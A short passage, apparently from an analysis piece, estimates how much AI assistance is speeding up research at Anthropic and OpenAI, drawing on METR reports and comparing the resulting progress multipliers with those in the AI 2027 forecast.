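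Low success rates for agents working alone do not rule this out. People at Anthropic told METR that AI was advancing research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work. An agent that fails at a four-hour task without help may still save its user two hours. But OpenAI found success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that runs and serves its models, so the time saved probably varies a lot by type of work.

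METR's range is wide enough that either side could be right. If progress at Anthropic had sped up by 1.3x, with 80% of that due to AI, the progress multiplier in October would have been about 1.5, the value AI 2027 gave for early 2026. With a 3x speedup, the multiplier would have been 4.2, slightly above its value in AI 2027 for March 2027.
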